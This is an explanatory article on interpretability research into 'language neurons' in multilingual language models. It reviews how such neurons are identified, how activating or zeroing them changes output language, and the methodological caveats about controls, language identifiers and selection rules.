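# Switching a Language Model's Output Language by Activating or Suppressing Language Neurons

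## Neurons, output language and what a causal test can show

A large language model trained on text in many languages can write in many of them. The prompt usually determines which one, so a question in French usually gets an answer in French. Language neurons are small computing units in the model that are active mostly while it processes one particular language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, and Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, reported that about one per cent of a model's neurons, or fewer, fire mainly on text in one or two languages. Both groups then changed the values of these neurons while the model was running, and this often changed the output language without any change to the prompt.

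### From a neuron to the next word

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 50,257 of them. At every step, the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token to add to the text. It has no separate step for choosing a language, and its output is French when the tokens it picks are French. Anything that raises the scores of enough French tokens relative to other tokens can therefore switch the output to French, whether or not it has much to do with French specifically.

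The model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token of the text. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it, so the vector is a running sum of the layers' contributions, called the residual stream. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Neurons, in the usual sense, are the units of the feed-forward part. Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Kojima and colleagues list 1,359,872 for the same model, which is the total if one counts every output of every weight matrix in the layers, including those in attention. "One per cent of the neurons" therefore refers to a different kind of set in each paper.

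*Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the many current models whose feed-forward layers have a gate, in a design with the name SwiGLU. Each neuron in such a layer has three weight vectors, all fixed after training: one for the gate, one for the input and one for the output. If $x$ is the residual stream at some token, after a rescaling step, the neuron's value there is

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

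SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The gate part thus largely determines whether the neuron has any effect at this token, while the input part mostly determines the sign of $a$. The layer then adds $a \, w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. The weights are the same at every token. Experimenters overwrite the value $a$, which varies from token to token.

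*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) shows how this addition affects the output. The score of a token $t$ is the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's vector, $u_t$, so the neuron changes the score by $a \times (u_t \cdot w_{\text{out}})$. The factor in brackets is constant, so every neuron has a fixed ranking of the whole vocabulary, and its value $a$ at a given token sets how far the scores move. If the factor is 0.5 for the token "maison" and the neuron's value is 2, the score of "maison" rises by 1, and its odds against a token whose score has not moved are multiplied by about 2.7. If the neuron's value is −2, the score falls by 1 and those odds are divided by about 2.7.

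Geva and colleagues studied an older type of layer, without a gate, but the algebra carries over because the gate only changes how the value is computed. The algebra leaves out the later layers, which take the altered residual stream as input. For a neuron near the bottom of the model, the indirect effect through those layers may well be larger than the direct one.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron's value can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the same neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active whenever the gate part alone exceeds zero. By this measure, a neuron could be active on nearly all French text and still lower the scores of French tokens.

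### Five claims under one name

Calling a neuron French-specific can mean at least five things. It can mean that the neuron fires mainly on French, that activating it is enough to make the model produce French (sufficiency), or that suppressing it prevents the model from producing French normally (necessity). Often it also implies that the intervention does not impair other languages (selectivity). The strongest claim is that the neuron represents French itself, rather than the Latin alphabet or a set of common French tokens (identity).

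A restaurant that normally serves Italian food only on Tuesdays illustrates the difference between correlation, sufficiency and necessity. An accordionist plays there only on Tuesdays, but hiring him for a Thursday would not change the menu. A phone call from the owner is sufficient to get Italian food served on any night, but it isn't necessary, because the kitchen calendar has the same effect and on most Tuesdays the owner doesn't call. The gas supply is necessary but not specific to Italian food, since cutting it off also stops the Thai dishes. Pasta meets all of these criteria. The cook uses it almost only on Tuesdays, a Thursday delivery of nothing but pasta leads to Italian dishes, and removing it disrupts Tuesday's usual menu but not the Thai one. Pasta is still not the same thing as Italian cuisine, since a dinner of risotto and polenta would be just as Italian. Similarly, a neuron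 for Cyrillic letters, or for some very frequent French word endings, could meet these criteria without representing the language as a whole.

Observation is enough to support the firing claim, but little else. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with refusal, where a model declines a request. If one can predict refusals from the values in a layer, refusal is decodable there, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. If altering the layer changes how often the model refuses, the alteration works under the conditions tested, but this does not show that the refusal mechanism has been found. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) makes the same distinction for language, between being able to read the language from a model's internal state and being able to control it there.

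Under the strict definitions in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it eliminates the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. Experiments that activate language neurons do not meet this definition of sufficiency, because they overwrite perhaps a few thousand values and leave the rest of the model running, including the parts that already enable it to write French. A success shows that the change was enough to switch this model's output to French on these prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such results more modestly, saying that steering suggests sufficiency "in a context" and that ablation (switching a component off) suggests necessity for a particular distribution of inputs.

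Even these modest results can mislead readers about how the model works without intervention. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that a model may have several routes to the same output, in which case switching off a component it uses changes little. The survey also describes a 2024 experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention changed the model's answer through a previously dormant pathway. Changing a neuron's activation can therefore switch the output language even if that neuron plays no part in the model's ordinary choice of language.

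Selectivity is partly a matter of degree, and some researchers now include it in their definition of language-specific neurons. *CRANE* (2026) counts a set of neurons as specific to a language only if intervening on it harms performance in that language more than in others, under the same intervention budget. The identity claim is harder to test because language, script and vocabulary all change together in ordinary text, so switching neurons on and off with such text cannot separate them. Joshi and colleagues raise the same problem for sentiment and topic, where testing whether a model treats the two separately requires cases in which only one changes. Such cases exist for languages (Serbian has two alphabets), but experimenters have to look for them.

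Many neurons also respond to more than one feature of the text. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, call a neuron monosemantic if it activates for exactly one feature, and polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons are expected in a model that has more features to represent than neurons, because it must store the features in overlapping combinations. One neuron that looked monosemantic for French also fired on French names in text that was not French. Silencing a single context neuron of this kind raised the prediction loss on French by 8 per cent in a model of 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in a model of 6.9 billion. Forcing a polysemantic neuron to its French value also disturbs its other functions, which is one way an intervention can fail to be selective. Single neurons can still be a useful unit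 of study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that roughly a hundred feed-forward neurons were enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B made verbs agree with their subjects.

### Measuring the output language

A steering experiment can produce thousands of texts, so a program usually identifies their language, commonly the classifier fastText. It adds up learned vectors for the words and short letter sequences in a text, and a linear layer turns the sum into a probability for each language it covers (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, *OpenLID-v3*, 2026). Kojima and colleagues counted a text as German if fastText gave German a score above 0.5, and reported the share of texts that passed, which researchers often call language accuracy. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026)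 uses a threshold of 0.98, so its percentages and those of Kojima and colleagues are not directly comparable.

The threshold is there because this kind of classifier always picks some language, even for computer code or broken characters. Fedorova and colleagues report that even with a threshold of 0.5, a lot of this text in one large web corpus was still labelled Ligurian, a regional language of north-western Italy. A model steered too hard also produces garbled text, and the classifier may label some of that as a language too.

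Language identifiers are also less reliable on short texts in closely related languages. "Je to obrovský problém" ("it is a huge problem"), for example, is correct in both Czech and Slovak. Tichý and Libovický (2026), in *CHALIS*, collected 655 sentences that are valid in both languages, about six words long on average, and ran several identifiers on them. OpenLID labelled 91 per cent of them Czech, while fastText labelled 62 per cent Slovak. The measured success of steering a model from Czech to Slovak could therefore depend on which identifier is used.

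Script causes worse errors. Tichý and Libovický also rewrote texts in Russian, Serbian and other Cyrillic-script languages in Latin letters. The identifiers were almost perfect on the originals, but fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID all scored zero on the rewritten versions. Fedorova and colleagues found the same problem in real data. An earlier version of OpenLID recognized Serbian only in Cyrillic and labeled Latin-script Serbian as Bosnian or Croatian. As a result, half of the text labeled Bosnian in one corpus was Serbian. This is a problem for anyone testing the identity claim, because the identifiers used to measure output language confuse language with script.

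A single language label cannot describe mixed text. When Tang and colleagues silenced the neurons for Simplified Chinese in LLaMA-2 70B, one answer contained a mix of Traditional characters, whole English sentences and a place name written half in characters and half in Latin letters. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested language identifiers on sentences that combine two languages. Most almost never named both, and the best result for any language pair was 16 per cent. *OLA* (2026) classifies each sentence separately and takes a majority vote, which tolerates stray foreign phrases but also hides them. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) reports errors by token, by line and by whole response. Its token-level check uses Unicode character codes, which distinguish Japanese from English well enough but barely distinguish Spanish from English.

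### Text quality and random neurons

A model's output can be in the target language and still be worthless as text. Kojima and colleagues gave BLOOM, a multilingual model, a translation prompt that did not name the target language, and activated its German neurons. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the share of German outputs rose from 0 to 56 per cent on one test set. The BLEU score, which measures overlap in wording with a reference translation on a scale up to 100, stayed at 1.3. BLOOM's outputs tended to be unrelated to the source sentence or to repeat it in English. *Language Arithmetics* (2025), a later study that activated neurons differently, lists the quality and fluency of forced outputs among the areas its experiments left underexplored.

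For suppression the common measure is perplexity. To compute it, one runs the model over existing text, takes the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and exponentiates:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{preceding tokens})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Tang and colleagues measured perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. If perplexity on French rises after an intervention, the model has become worse at predicting French text. Perplexity does not measure which language the model would produce when generating text freely.

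All these measures can also change for reasons unrelated to language. Overwriting thousands of values at once may put the network into states that never arose in training, and it may then do badly at everything. The test therefore needs a control in which the experimenter changes the same number of neurons in the same way but picks them at random. Tang and colleagues ran one on LLaMA-2 70B, with GPT-4 grading the answers from 1 to 10. Answers in Chinese averaged 4.30 from the intact model, 4.18 with random neurons silenced and 2.46 with the Chinese neurons silenced. General damage from silencing that many neurons does not explain a gap of this size.

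Silencing random neurons is a weaker control than it looks, however. To qualify as a candidate in that model, a neuron had to be active on more than 51.5 per cent of tokens in at least one language, a threshold Tang and colleagues set at the 95th percentile of all activation rates. The candidates are also concentrated in the first and last layers. A neuron picked at random from the whole model usually fires much less often and usually sits in a middle layer, so silencing it removes less. A stricter test would use random neurons from the same layers that fire about as often as the language neurons. The equivalent test for activation would set these matched neurons to their own average values on text in the target language and check whether the model still switches to that language.

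## How neurons are labelled language-specific and how their values are changed

Every steering experiment starts from a list of neurons chosen by a selection rule. Researchers use several rules, and two of them can yield almost entirely different neurons for the same language in the same model. Researchers also change the neurons' values in several ways, which don't all have the same effect.

### LAPE step by step

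Tang and colleagues introduced the most common selection rule, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). It requires only continuous text sorted by language, and they used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese.

A program runs this text through the model and records, for every neuron and every token, whether the neuron's gate value is above zero. The neuron's firing rate $p_k$ is the share of tokens in language $k$ for which its gate value is above zero. Only the sign matters, so a value of 0.01 counts as much as a value of 5.

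Take a neuron that fires on 60 per cent of Russian tokens and on 5 per cent of English and French ones. The next step divides each rate by the sum of all three, 0.70, which gives shares of 0.857 for Russian and 0.071 for each of the others. If someone draws a token at random from an equal mix of the three languages and the neuron fires on it, the token is Russian with a probability of 0.857. The LAPE score is the entropy of these shares:

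$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k, \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{k'} p_{k'}}$$

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread across the languages. Russian contributes 0.13 to the sum and the other two languages contribute 0.19 each, so the neuron's entropy is 0.51 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if the neuron fired only on Russian, and ln 3, or 1.10, if it fired equally often on all three languages.

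A low score isn't enough to label a neuron language-specific, because the score depends only on the ratios between the firing rates. A neuron with rates of 0.6, 0.05 and 0.05 per cent would also score 0.51, although it is inactive on more than 99 per cent of tokens. The activity threshold, set at the 95th percentile of all firing rates, excludes such neurons. From the rest, the procedure selects those with the lowest scores until it has one per cent of all neurons in the model. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, give score cut-offs of 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B, close to the 0.515 for LLaMA-2 70B. The Russian neuron in the example would pass in all three models.

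The same threshold determines which languages a neuron counts towards. According to *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025), a neuron counts towards every language in which its rate reaches the threshold, not only the one with the highest rate. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues' counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500, but there are only about 23,000 different neurons, so each neuron counts towards one and a half languages on average. The threshold can also hide overlap between languages. If it is 0.515, a neuron with rates of 0.60 on Russian and 0.50 on Ukrainian would count only towards Russian.

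The one per cent cutoff is a chosen setting. The procedure would select one per cent of the neurons in any model with enough active neurons, even if none of them had much to do with language, because some neurons always have the lowest scores. When *Language Arithmetics* raises the cutoff from 1 to 5 per cent, the number of French neurons in Llama 3.1 8B rises from 269 to 1,786.

Some researchers have adjusted the rule for this reason. Kargaran and colleagues say LAPE depends heavily on its thresholds. The default settings select very different numbers of neurons for different languages, so they take around 400 for each language instead. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract a multiple of the neuron's highest firing rate from its entropy. If two neurons' firing rates have the same ratios between languages,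 the more active neuron then ranks as more specific.

### The languages in the comparison

The Russian neuron can lose its label without any change to the model if Russian is compared with Ukrainian and Bulgarian instead of English and French. If the neuron fires on 60 per cent of tokens in each of the three Cyrillic languages, each share is one third and the score rises to its maximum of 1.10. The neuron may simply respond to Cyrillic letters. The first comparison could not have revealed this because Russian was the only language in it written in Cyrillic. Tang and colleagues list this dependence on the set of languages as a limitation of their method.

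Adding languages, unlike replacing them, raises the maximum score. With 21 languages it is ln 21, or 3.04. A neuron that fires equally often on Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian, and on no other language, still scores 1.10, but this is now low relative to the maximum. The neuron could be selected as language-specific again, this time with three labels.

Kargaran and colleagues met this problem in practice when they ran LAPE on English and eleven programming languages. C# and Java resemble several of the others so closely that neurons specific to them were hard to find, much as in the Ukrainian example. Neurons that matter for English but not for other human languages are also hard to isolate. When they compared English only with programming languages, however, they did find English neurons whose removal barely affected the other languages.

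*Language Arithmetics* covers 21 languages, but Russian, Hindi, Arabic, Korean and Tibetan are each the only one in their script. In Llama 3.1 8B, Tibetan has 1,492 neurons, Hindi 781 and Chinese 681, while most languages in Latin script have between 270 and 480. The paper concludes that complex writing systems need dedicated neurons. That may be right, but because Hindi is the only language in the set written in Devanagari, any neuron for that script automatically counts as a Hindi neuron. Russian and Arabic, with about 400 neurons each, don't fit the pattern well either, since Swedish has 420.

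Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, ran LAPE on the seven languages of the original study and, separately, on English and nine South Asian languages. The second set includes both Hindi and Marathi, which are written in Devanagari, so a neuron that responds only to the script would probably be labelled with both languages. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which also uses LAPE, calls the selected neurons "language-associated", which is a better name for what the score measures.

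### Ranking neurons by average precision

Kojima and colleagues treated each neuron as a detector for one language and measured how well it detected that language. They adapted a method that Cuadros, Zappella and Apostoloff published in 2022 for finding neurons that respond to word-level concepts. The older method summarized a text by the neuron's highest value in it. Kojima and colleagues used the average over all tokens instead, because a language neuron should be active throughout a text rather than only at one word.

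They ran 500 texts in each of six languages through the model, which gives every neuron 3,000 average values. To test a neuron for German, one sorts the 3,000 texts by this value, from highest to lowest, and looks at where the German ones end up. If $r_i$ is the position of the $i$-th German text in the sorted list and $N$ is the number of German texts, then

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

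Suppose six texts, two of them German, are ranked from the neuron's highest value to its lowest. The average precision (AP) is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83, if the German texts come first and third, and (1/5 + 2/6)/2, or 0.27, if they come last. With 500 German texts among 3,000, a perfect detector has an AP of 1, and a neuron unrelated to German has an AP of about 0.17. The lowest possible AP is about 0.09, for a neuron whose values are lower on every German text than on any other text.

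A neuron with this minimum score distinguishes German from the other languages as reliably as one with a perfect score, but with the opposite sign. Kojima and colleagues therefore keep the 1,000 neurons with the highest AP and the 1,000 with the lowest. LAPE excludes most neurons of the second type because their entropy is close to the maximum. A neuron that is negative on German and positive elsewhere fires at a low rate on German and at similar, higher rates on the other languages.

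Average precision also depends on which languages are being compared. A neuron that responds to both Swedish and Danish would rank Danish texts among the Swedish ones, which would lower its AP for Swedish. The method therefore tends to exclude shared neurons. In the small multilingual model XGLM-564M, no two languages shared more than 93 of their 2,000 neurons, less than 5 per cent. In the smallest BLOOM model, French and Spanish shared 168, or 8 per cent. LAPE allows more sharing. *Language Arithmetics* counts 290 neurons common to Swedish and Danish in Llama 3.1, at least two thirds of each language's list. These figures come from different models and languages, but the selection rules alone would make the overlap larger under LAPE.

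### Selection without a comparison

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, select neurons by what happens when one removes them. Their method has the name Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection (PLND). They count any single row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in the attention part. If $h$ is the input to a layer for some text, the importance of neuron $j$ for that text is the distance between the layer's output with and without it:

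$$\mathrm{Imp}(j) = \lVert \mathrm{layer}_{\text{without } j}(h) - \mathrm{layer}(h) \rVert_2$$

Computing this one neuron at a time would need a separate run for every neuron and every text. The feed-forward part doesn't need these runs, because removing a neuron takes away exactly its contribution $a_t w_{\text{out}}$ at each token $t$. The neuron's importance for a text is therefore $\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}$. A strongly negative value counts as much as a strongly positive one, and a neuron with a longer output vector counts for more. LAPE takes neither into account. For the query and key matrices in attention, the method approximates the importance by the change in attention weights.

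A neuron belongs to a language if its importance exceeds a fixed threshold on every text in that language, so using more texts can remove neurons from the language's list but never add them. The condition involves no comparison with other languages. A neuron that handles punctuation or sentence boundaries could therefore be important in every French, German and Chinese text and appear on all three lists. Zhao and colleagues found overlap, especially between related languages, and used additional experiments to argue that the model does not need the shared neurons for general comprehension and reasoning.

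They switched off about 0.13 per cent of all neurons in this way and compared the result with switching off the same number at random. This control is particularly weak for PLND, which selects neurons because removing them has a large effect. Removing them should therefore do more damage than removing random ones, whether or not they have anything to do with language. A fairer control would be to switch off neurons that are equally important for a different language.

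Mondal and colleagues designed their alternative to LAPE specifically to avoid the dependence on the language set. They also object to the threshold of zero, since negative values can carry information. In their rule a neuron is relevant to a language if its value often exceeds the 90th percentile of values, and the neurons that do so most often make the list. They write the relevance of a neuron as

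$$r = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(h > P_{90}(h))\right]$$

where $h$ is the neuron's value on text in the language and $P_{90}(h)$ is the 90th percentile of that same neuron's values. Read literally, the formula cannot rank anything, because every neuron exceeds its own 90th percentile about 10 per cent of the time. It works only if the percentile comes from a larger pool, for instance all neurons together, and their text does speak of "the overall activation distribution".

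Even on that reading, the rule removes the dependence on other languages by removing the comparison with them, so it cannot show that a neuron is specific to one language. A neuron that is highly active on Hindi makes the Hindi list even if it is just as active on Vietnamese. Tang and colleagues had tested a similar idea, labelling a neuron as specific to a language if it fired on more than 95 per cent of the tokens. When they switched off these neurons, the damage showed no clear relation to the language.

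When Mondal and colleagues applied LAPE and the percentile rule to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, the two rules selected mostly different neurons. A neuron that one rule labels as a "Hindi neuron" is therefore usually not labelled that way by the other, even within the same model. If an intervention on one set fails, that is only weak evidence about the other set. Among newer rules, *CRANE* selects neurons by their contribution to the model's predictions, and distribution-aware selection compares the full range of a neuron's values between languages.

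### Few neurons for English, and different layers in different models

LAPE finds far fewer neurons for English than for other languages. In LLaMA-2 70B, it finds 836 for English, out of about 23,000, and between 4,980 and 6,154 for each of the other six languages. The gap remains in newer models. *Language Arithmetics* finds 61 English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, where the next-lowest count is 269 for French, and 32 in Mistral Nemo, where the next-lowest is 130 for German.

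Tang and colleagues suggest that a language needs fewer neurons of its own if it dominates the training data, and English made up 89.7 per cent of LLaMA-2's. Their figures for BLOOM support a link with the training data. English made up only 33.7 per cent of BLOOM's data, and their counts by layer add up to 445 neurons for English, 551 for Vietnamese and 653 for Chinese, a much smaller gap than in LLaMA-2. Indonesian, with 1.4 per cent of the data, has by far the most, about 2,800.

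The link does not show that English needs few neurons, though. Perhaps the model also uses its English neurons for other languages. They would then activate on text in every language and have high entropy, so LAPE would not select them, however important they are for English. LAPE may also miss some English neurons because it only counts activations above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* finds neurons whose negative values separate English from the other languages. Average-precision ranking doesn't find fewer neurons for English, but only because it assigns a fixed 2,000 to every language.

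Language neurons are concentrated in the first and last few layers of the model. In LLaMA-2 70B, which has 80 layers, the second layer has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. Kojima and colleagues likewise found most of theirs in the first and last few layers of XGLM, BLOOM and LLaMA-2. To explain the pattern, Tang and colleagues gave the model the same questions in different languages and measured how similar its internal vectors were at each layer. The similarity rose quickly, peaked and then fell. They conclude that the first layers convert each language into a shared representation and the last ones convert it back into words of a particular language. But the first and last layers are also closest to the input and output tokens, so neurons for common French word pieces would be concentrated there too.

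In newer models, most candidate neurons are in late layers. *Language Arithmetics* reports that they are concentrated in layers 17 to 28 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, with only small peaks near the beginning. Mondal and colleagues found the same tendency with seven languages. Their counts for the individual languages add up to 39 in the first layer of Llama 3.1 and 942 in the twenty-ninth.

The age of the model can't be the whole explanation. BLOOM dates from 2022, yet only 27 of the roughly 6,000 neuron-language pairs that LAPE selects in its 7.1-billion-parameter version are in the first fifteen layers, which make up half the model. In smaller versions of BLOOM, average-precision ranking found neurons in both the first and last layers for most languages. The result therefore seems to depend on the selection rule, though model size may also matter. It also depends on the languages. When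 Kargaran and colleagues applied LAPE to programming languages and English, the neurons were concentrated in the lower layers, even in Llama 3.1 8B. A claim that language neurons are in the last layers therefore needs to specify the model, the selection rule and the set of languages.

### Changing the values

The experimenter then changes the values of the listed neurons at every token while the model runs. In the table, $a$ is the neuron's value at the current token, $\mu_k$ is its average value on text in language $k$, $t$ is the target language and $s$ is the language to suppress.

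| Intervention | New value | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | $0$ | suppressing | Tang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues |
| Replacement by the target mean | $\mu_t$ | activating | Tang and colleagues |
| Replacement by the target median | $\mathrm{median}_t$ | activating | Kojima and colleagues |
| Addition of the target mean | $a + \mu_t$ | activating | *Language Arithmetics* |
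| Addition of a difference of means | $a + \mu_t - \mu_{\text{others}}$ | activating | *Language Arithmetics*, for comparison |
| High percentile | $P_{90}$ on the target language | activating | Mondal and colleagues |
| Low percentile | $P_{10}$ on the language | suppressing | Mondal and colleagues |
| Replacement by the other languages' mean | average of $\mu_k$ over all $k \neq s$ | suppressing | *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* |
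| Negative constant | e.g. $-1$ | suppressing | *Language Arithmetics* |

Replacement gives the neuron the same value at every token. Suppose its average on French is 0.8, and its values on three tokens of an English prompt are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3. Replacement turns all three into 0.8, while addition turns them into 0.9, 0.6 and 1.1. Addition therefore preserves any information carried by the differences between tokens, which replacement loses. This is why *Language Arithmetics* describes addition as less destructive.

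However, addition overshoots once the model has switched to French. The neuron would then average 0.8 without intervention, but adding 0.8 at every token raises the average to 1.6. Replacement keeps it at 0.8. Adding the difference of means is more accurate at the start, because it shifts the neuron's value by exactly the gap between its averages on other languages and on French, but it still overshoots later.

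Kojima and colleagues average a neuron's values within each text, then take the median of these averages across texts, so a few unusual texts have little influence on the result. Neurons at the bottom of their ranking typically have low, often negative, values on the target language, so "activating" them means lowering their values. Experimenters can also combine interventions, for example by zeroing the neurons of the prompt's language while activating those of the target language.

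The effect also depends on which number the experimenter overwrites. Several of these studies, including Tang and colleagues' and *Language Arithmetics*, define a neuron's activation as the gate part alone, without the input part. This makes no difference for zeroing, because the product of the two parts is zero either way. But if the experimenter sets the gate to its French average, the input part still varies from token to token, and so can the sign of the neuron's contribution. Setting the gate this way therefore doesn't restore the neuron's typical French output.

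### Why zero is not the same as off

In older networks with the activation function ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, a neuron that does not respond to a text has the value zero, so zeroing it puts it in a state it is often in anyway. SiLU, the activation function in Llama and Mistral models, instead falls to about −0.28 when its input is −1.28 and approaches zero again only for strongly negative inputs. GELU, which BLOOM uses, has a similar dip to about −0.17.

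A neuron whose gate is at −0.2 on most text therefore still contributes something at every token, and the later layers were trained with that contribution present. Zeroing the neuron turns it off in the sense that it then adds nothing, but this may not be its normal state on text in other languages.

Zeroing can also be too weak. For example, a neuron's gate might average 0.05 on French and −0.20 on all other languages. LAPE could well label this neuron French, because its gate is mostly positive on French and mostly negative elsewhere. Zeroing the gate changes its French average by 0.05, only a fifth of the distance to its mean on other languages, while replacing it with that mean covers the whole distance. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* uses this replacement partly because it keeps the neuron within its usual range. As a check,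 the study also applied the replacement to the neurons that LAPE selects and found that it did not disadvantage them compared with zeroing.

Mondal and colleagues argue that setting a neuron's value to zero does not truly deactivate it. In their measurements of Llama 3.1 8B on English Wikipedia text, the mean across neurons is −0.26, the 75th percentile is −0.05 and the 90th is 0.17, so zero is higher than at least three quarters of all values. The 10th percentile is −0.68, which is lower than any value SiLU can produce, so these figures most likely describe the gate before SiLU. Zeroing an average neuron after SiLU still raises its value, because SiLU maps −0.26 to about −0.11 and zero to zero. The figures cover all neurons, and candidate language neurons may behave differently.

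In one experiment, *Language Arithmetics* suppressed the neurons of several major languages in turn. Setting them to zero did not have the desired effect, so the experimenters used −1 for Llama 3.1 and −2.5 for Mistral Nemo, where nothing between 0 and −2 was enough. According to the study's description, the overwritten number is the gate after the activation function, which never falls below −0.28 on its own. Zero would switch the neuron off, but −1 reverses the sign of the input part and multiplies it by a number more than three times as large as any negative value the gate could normally have. If the model then stops writing English, the reason may be the reversed contributions of these neurons rather than the absence of their usual ones.

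## Activating the neurons when the prompt names no target language

A language model can write from an empty prompt, and its output then depends only on its training and on chance. The empty prompt is therefore the simplest way to test whether activating language neurons is enough to set the output language. If a model writes German from an empty prompt after its German neurons are activated, no cue in the input can be responsible.

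### Writing from an empty prompt

Kojima and colleagues gave eight models only the special token that marks the start of a text and let them write up to 64 tokens. For each language, they took the 1,000 neurons ranked highest by average precision and the 1,000 ranked lowest, and held each at its median value on text in that language. They sampled 100 texts this way and 100 from the unmodified model, then counted how many in each set fastText assigned to the language. The table gives their results as percentages averaged over English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. The last column leaves out English.

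| Model | Share of neurons changed | Unmodified | Top 1,000 only | Bottom 1,000 only | Both | Both, without English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 0.90 | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 | 88.2 |
| XGLM-1.7B | 0.45 | 9.2 | 59.3 | 14.7 | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| XGLM-2.9B | 0.23 | 8.5 | 67.0 | 11.0 | 71.5 | 77.4 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.90 | 12.0 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 0.45 | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 | 93.6 |
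| BLOOM-3B | 0.29 | 12.2 | 54.3 | 57.8 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.15 | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 | 25.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.09 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 7.6 |

The unmodified models' averages are low partly because each text counts for at most one language, so the average over six languages can't exceed 16.7 per cent. The figures for single languages are more informative. In XGLM-564M, activating the neurons raised German from 0 to 95 per cent, Japanese from 7 to 99 and Spanish from 2 to 78.

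Kojima and colleagues compare these rates with those of the unmodified model, not with those of a model in which they changed random neurons. General disruption is still an unlikely explanation, because changing the same number of neurons produced German in one run and Japanese in another. But the missing control leaves open whether the ranking picked out special neurons or whether matched ones would have done as well.

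The effect is far weaker in Llama 2, and much of it comes from English. In the 13-billion-parameter version, English rose from 64 to 94 per cent, which accounts for half of the increase in the average. No other language got above 16 per cent. With only 100 texts per language, differences of a few points between such low rates could easily be due to chance.

### The bottom-ranked neurons

In BLOOM, holding the bottom-ranked neurons at their low target-language values matters as much as raising the top-ranked ones. For Chinese in BLOOM-1.7B, setting only the top 1,000 neurons produced Chinese in 1 per cent of texts, fewer than in the unmodified model, while setting only the bottom 1,000 produced it in 89 per cent. The pattern was reversed for German, which appeared in 60 per cent of texts when only the top neurons were set, in none when only the bottom ones were, and in 86 per cent when both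 were.

The two groups can also have much more effect together than separately. In Llama 2 7B, the top neurons alone brought Chinese to 2 per cent and the bottom ones to 4 per cent, but both together brought it to 50 per cent. One possible reason is that many bottom-ranked neurons raise the scores of tokens in other languages. Holding them low would then lower those scores while the top-ranked neurons promote the target language. In XGLM-2.9B, though, the bottom neurons add only 4.5 points to the average, and German does slightly worse with them than without.

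### What the texts look like

A text can pass the language test and still be of poor quality. With its Spanish neurons activated, XGLM-564M produced a list of South American countries in which Paraguay appears three times. BLOOM-1.7B produced a sentence that repeats "el problema de CiU" (CiU was a Catalan party alliance) dozens of times. Other samples resemble boilerplate from web pages, such as a Spanish cookie notice and a Japanese message about a delayed shipment.

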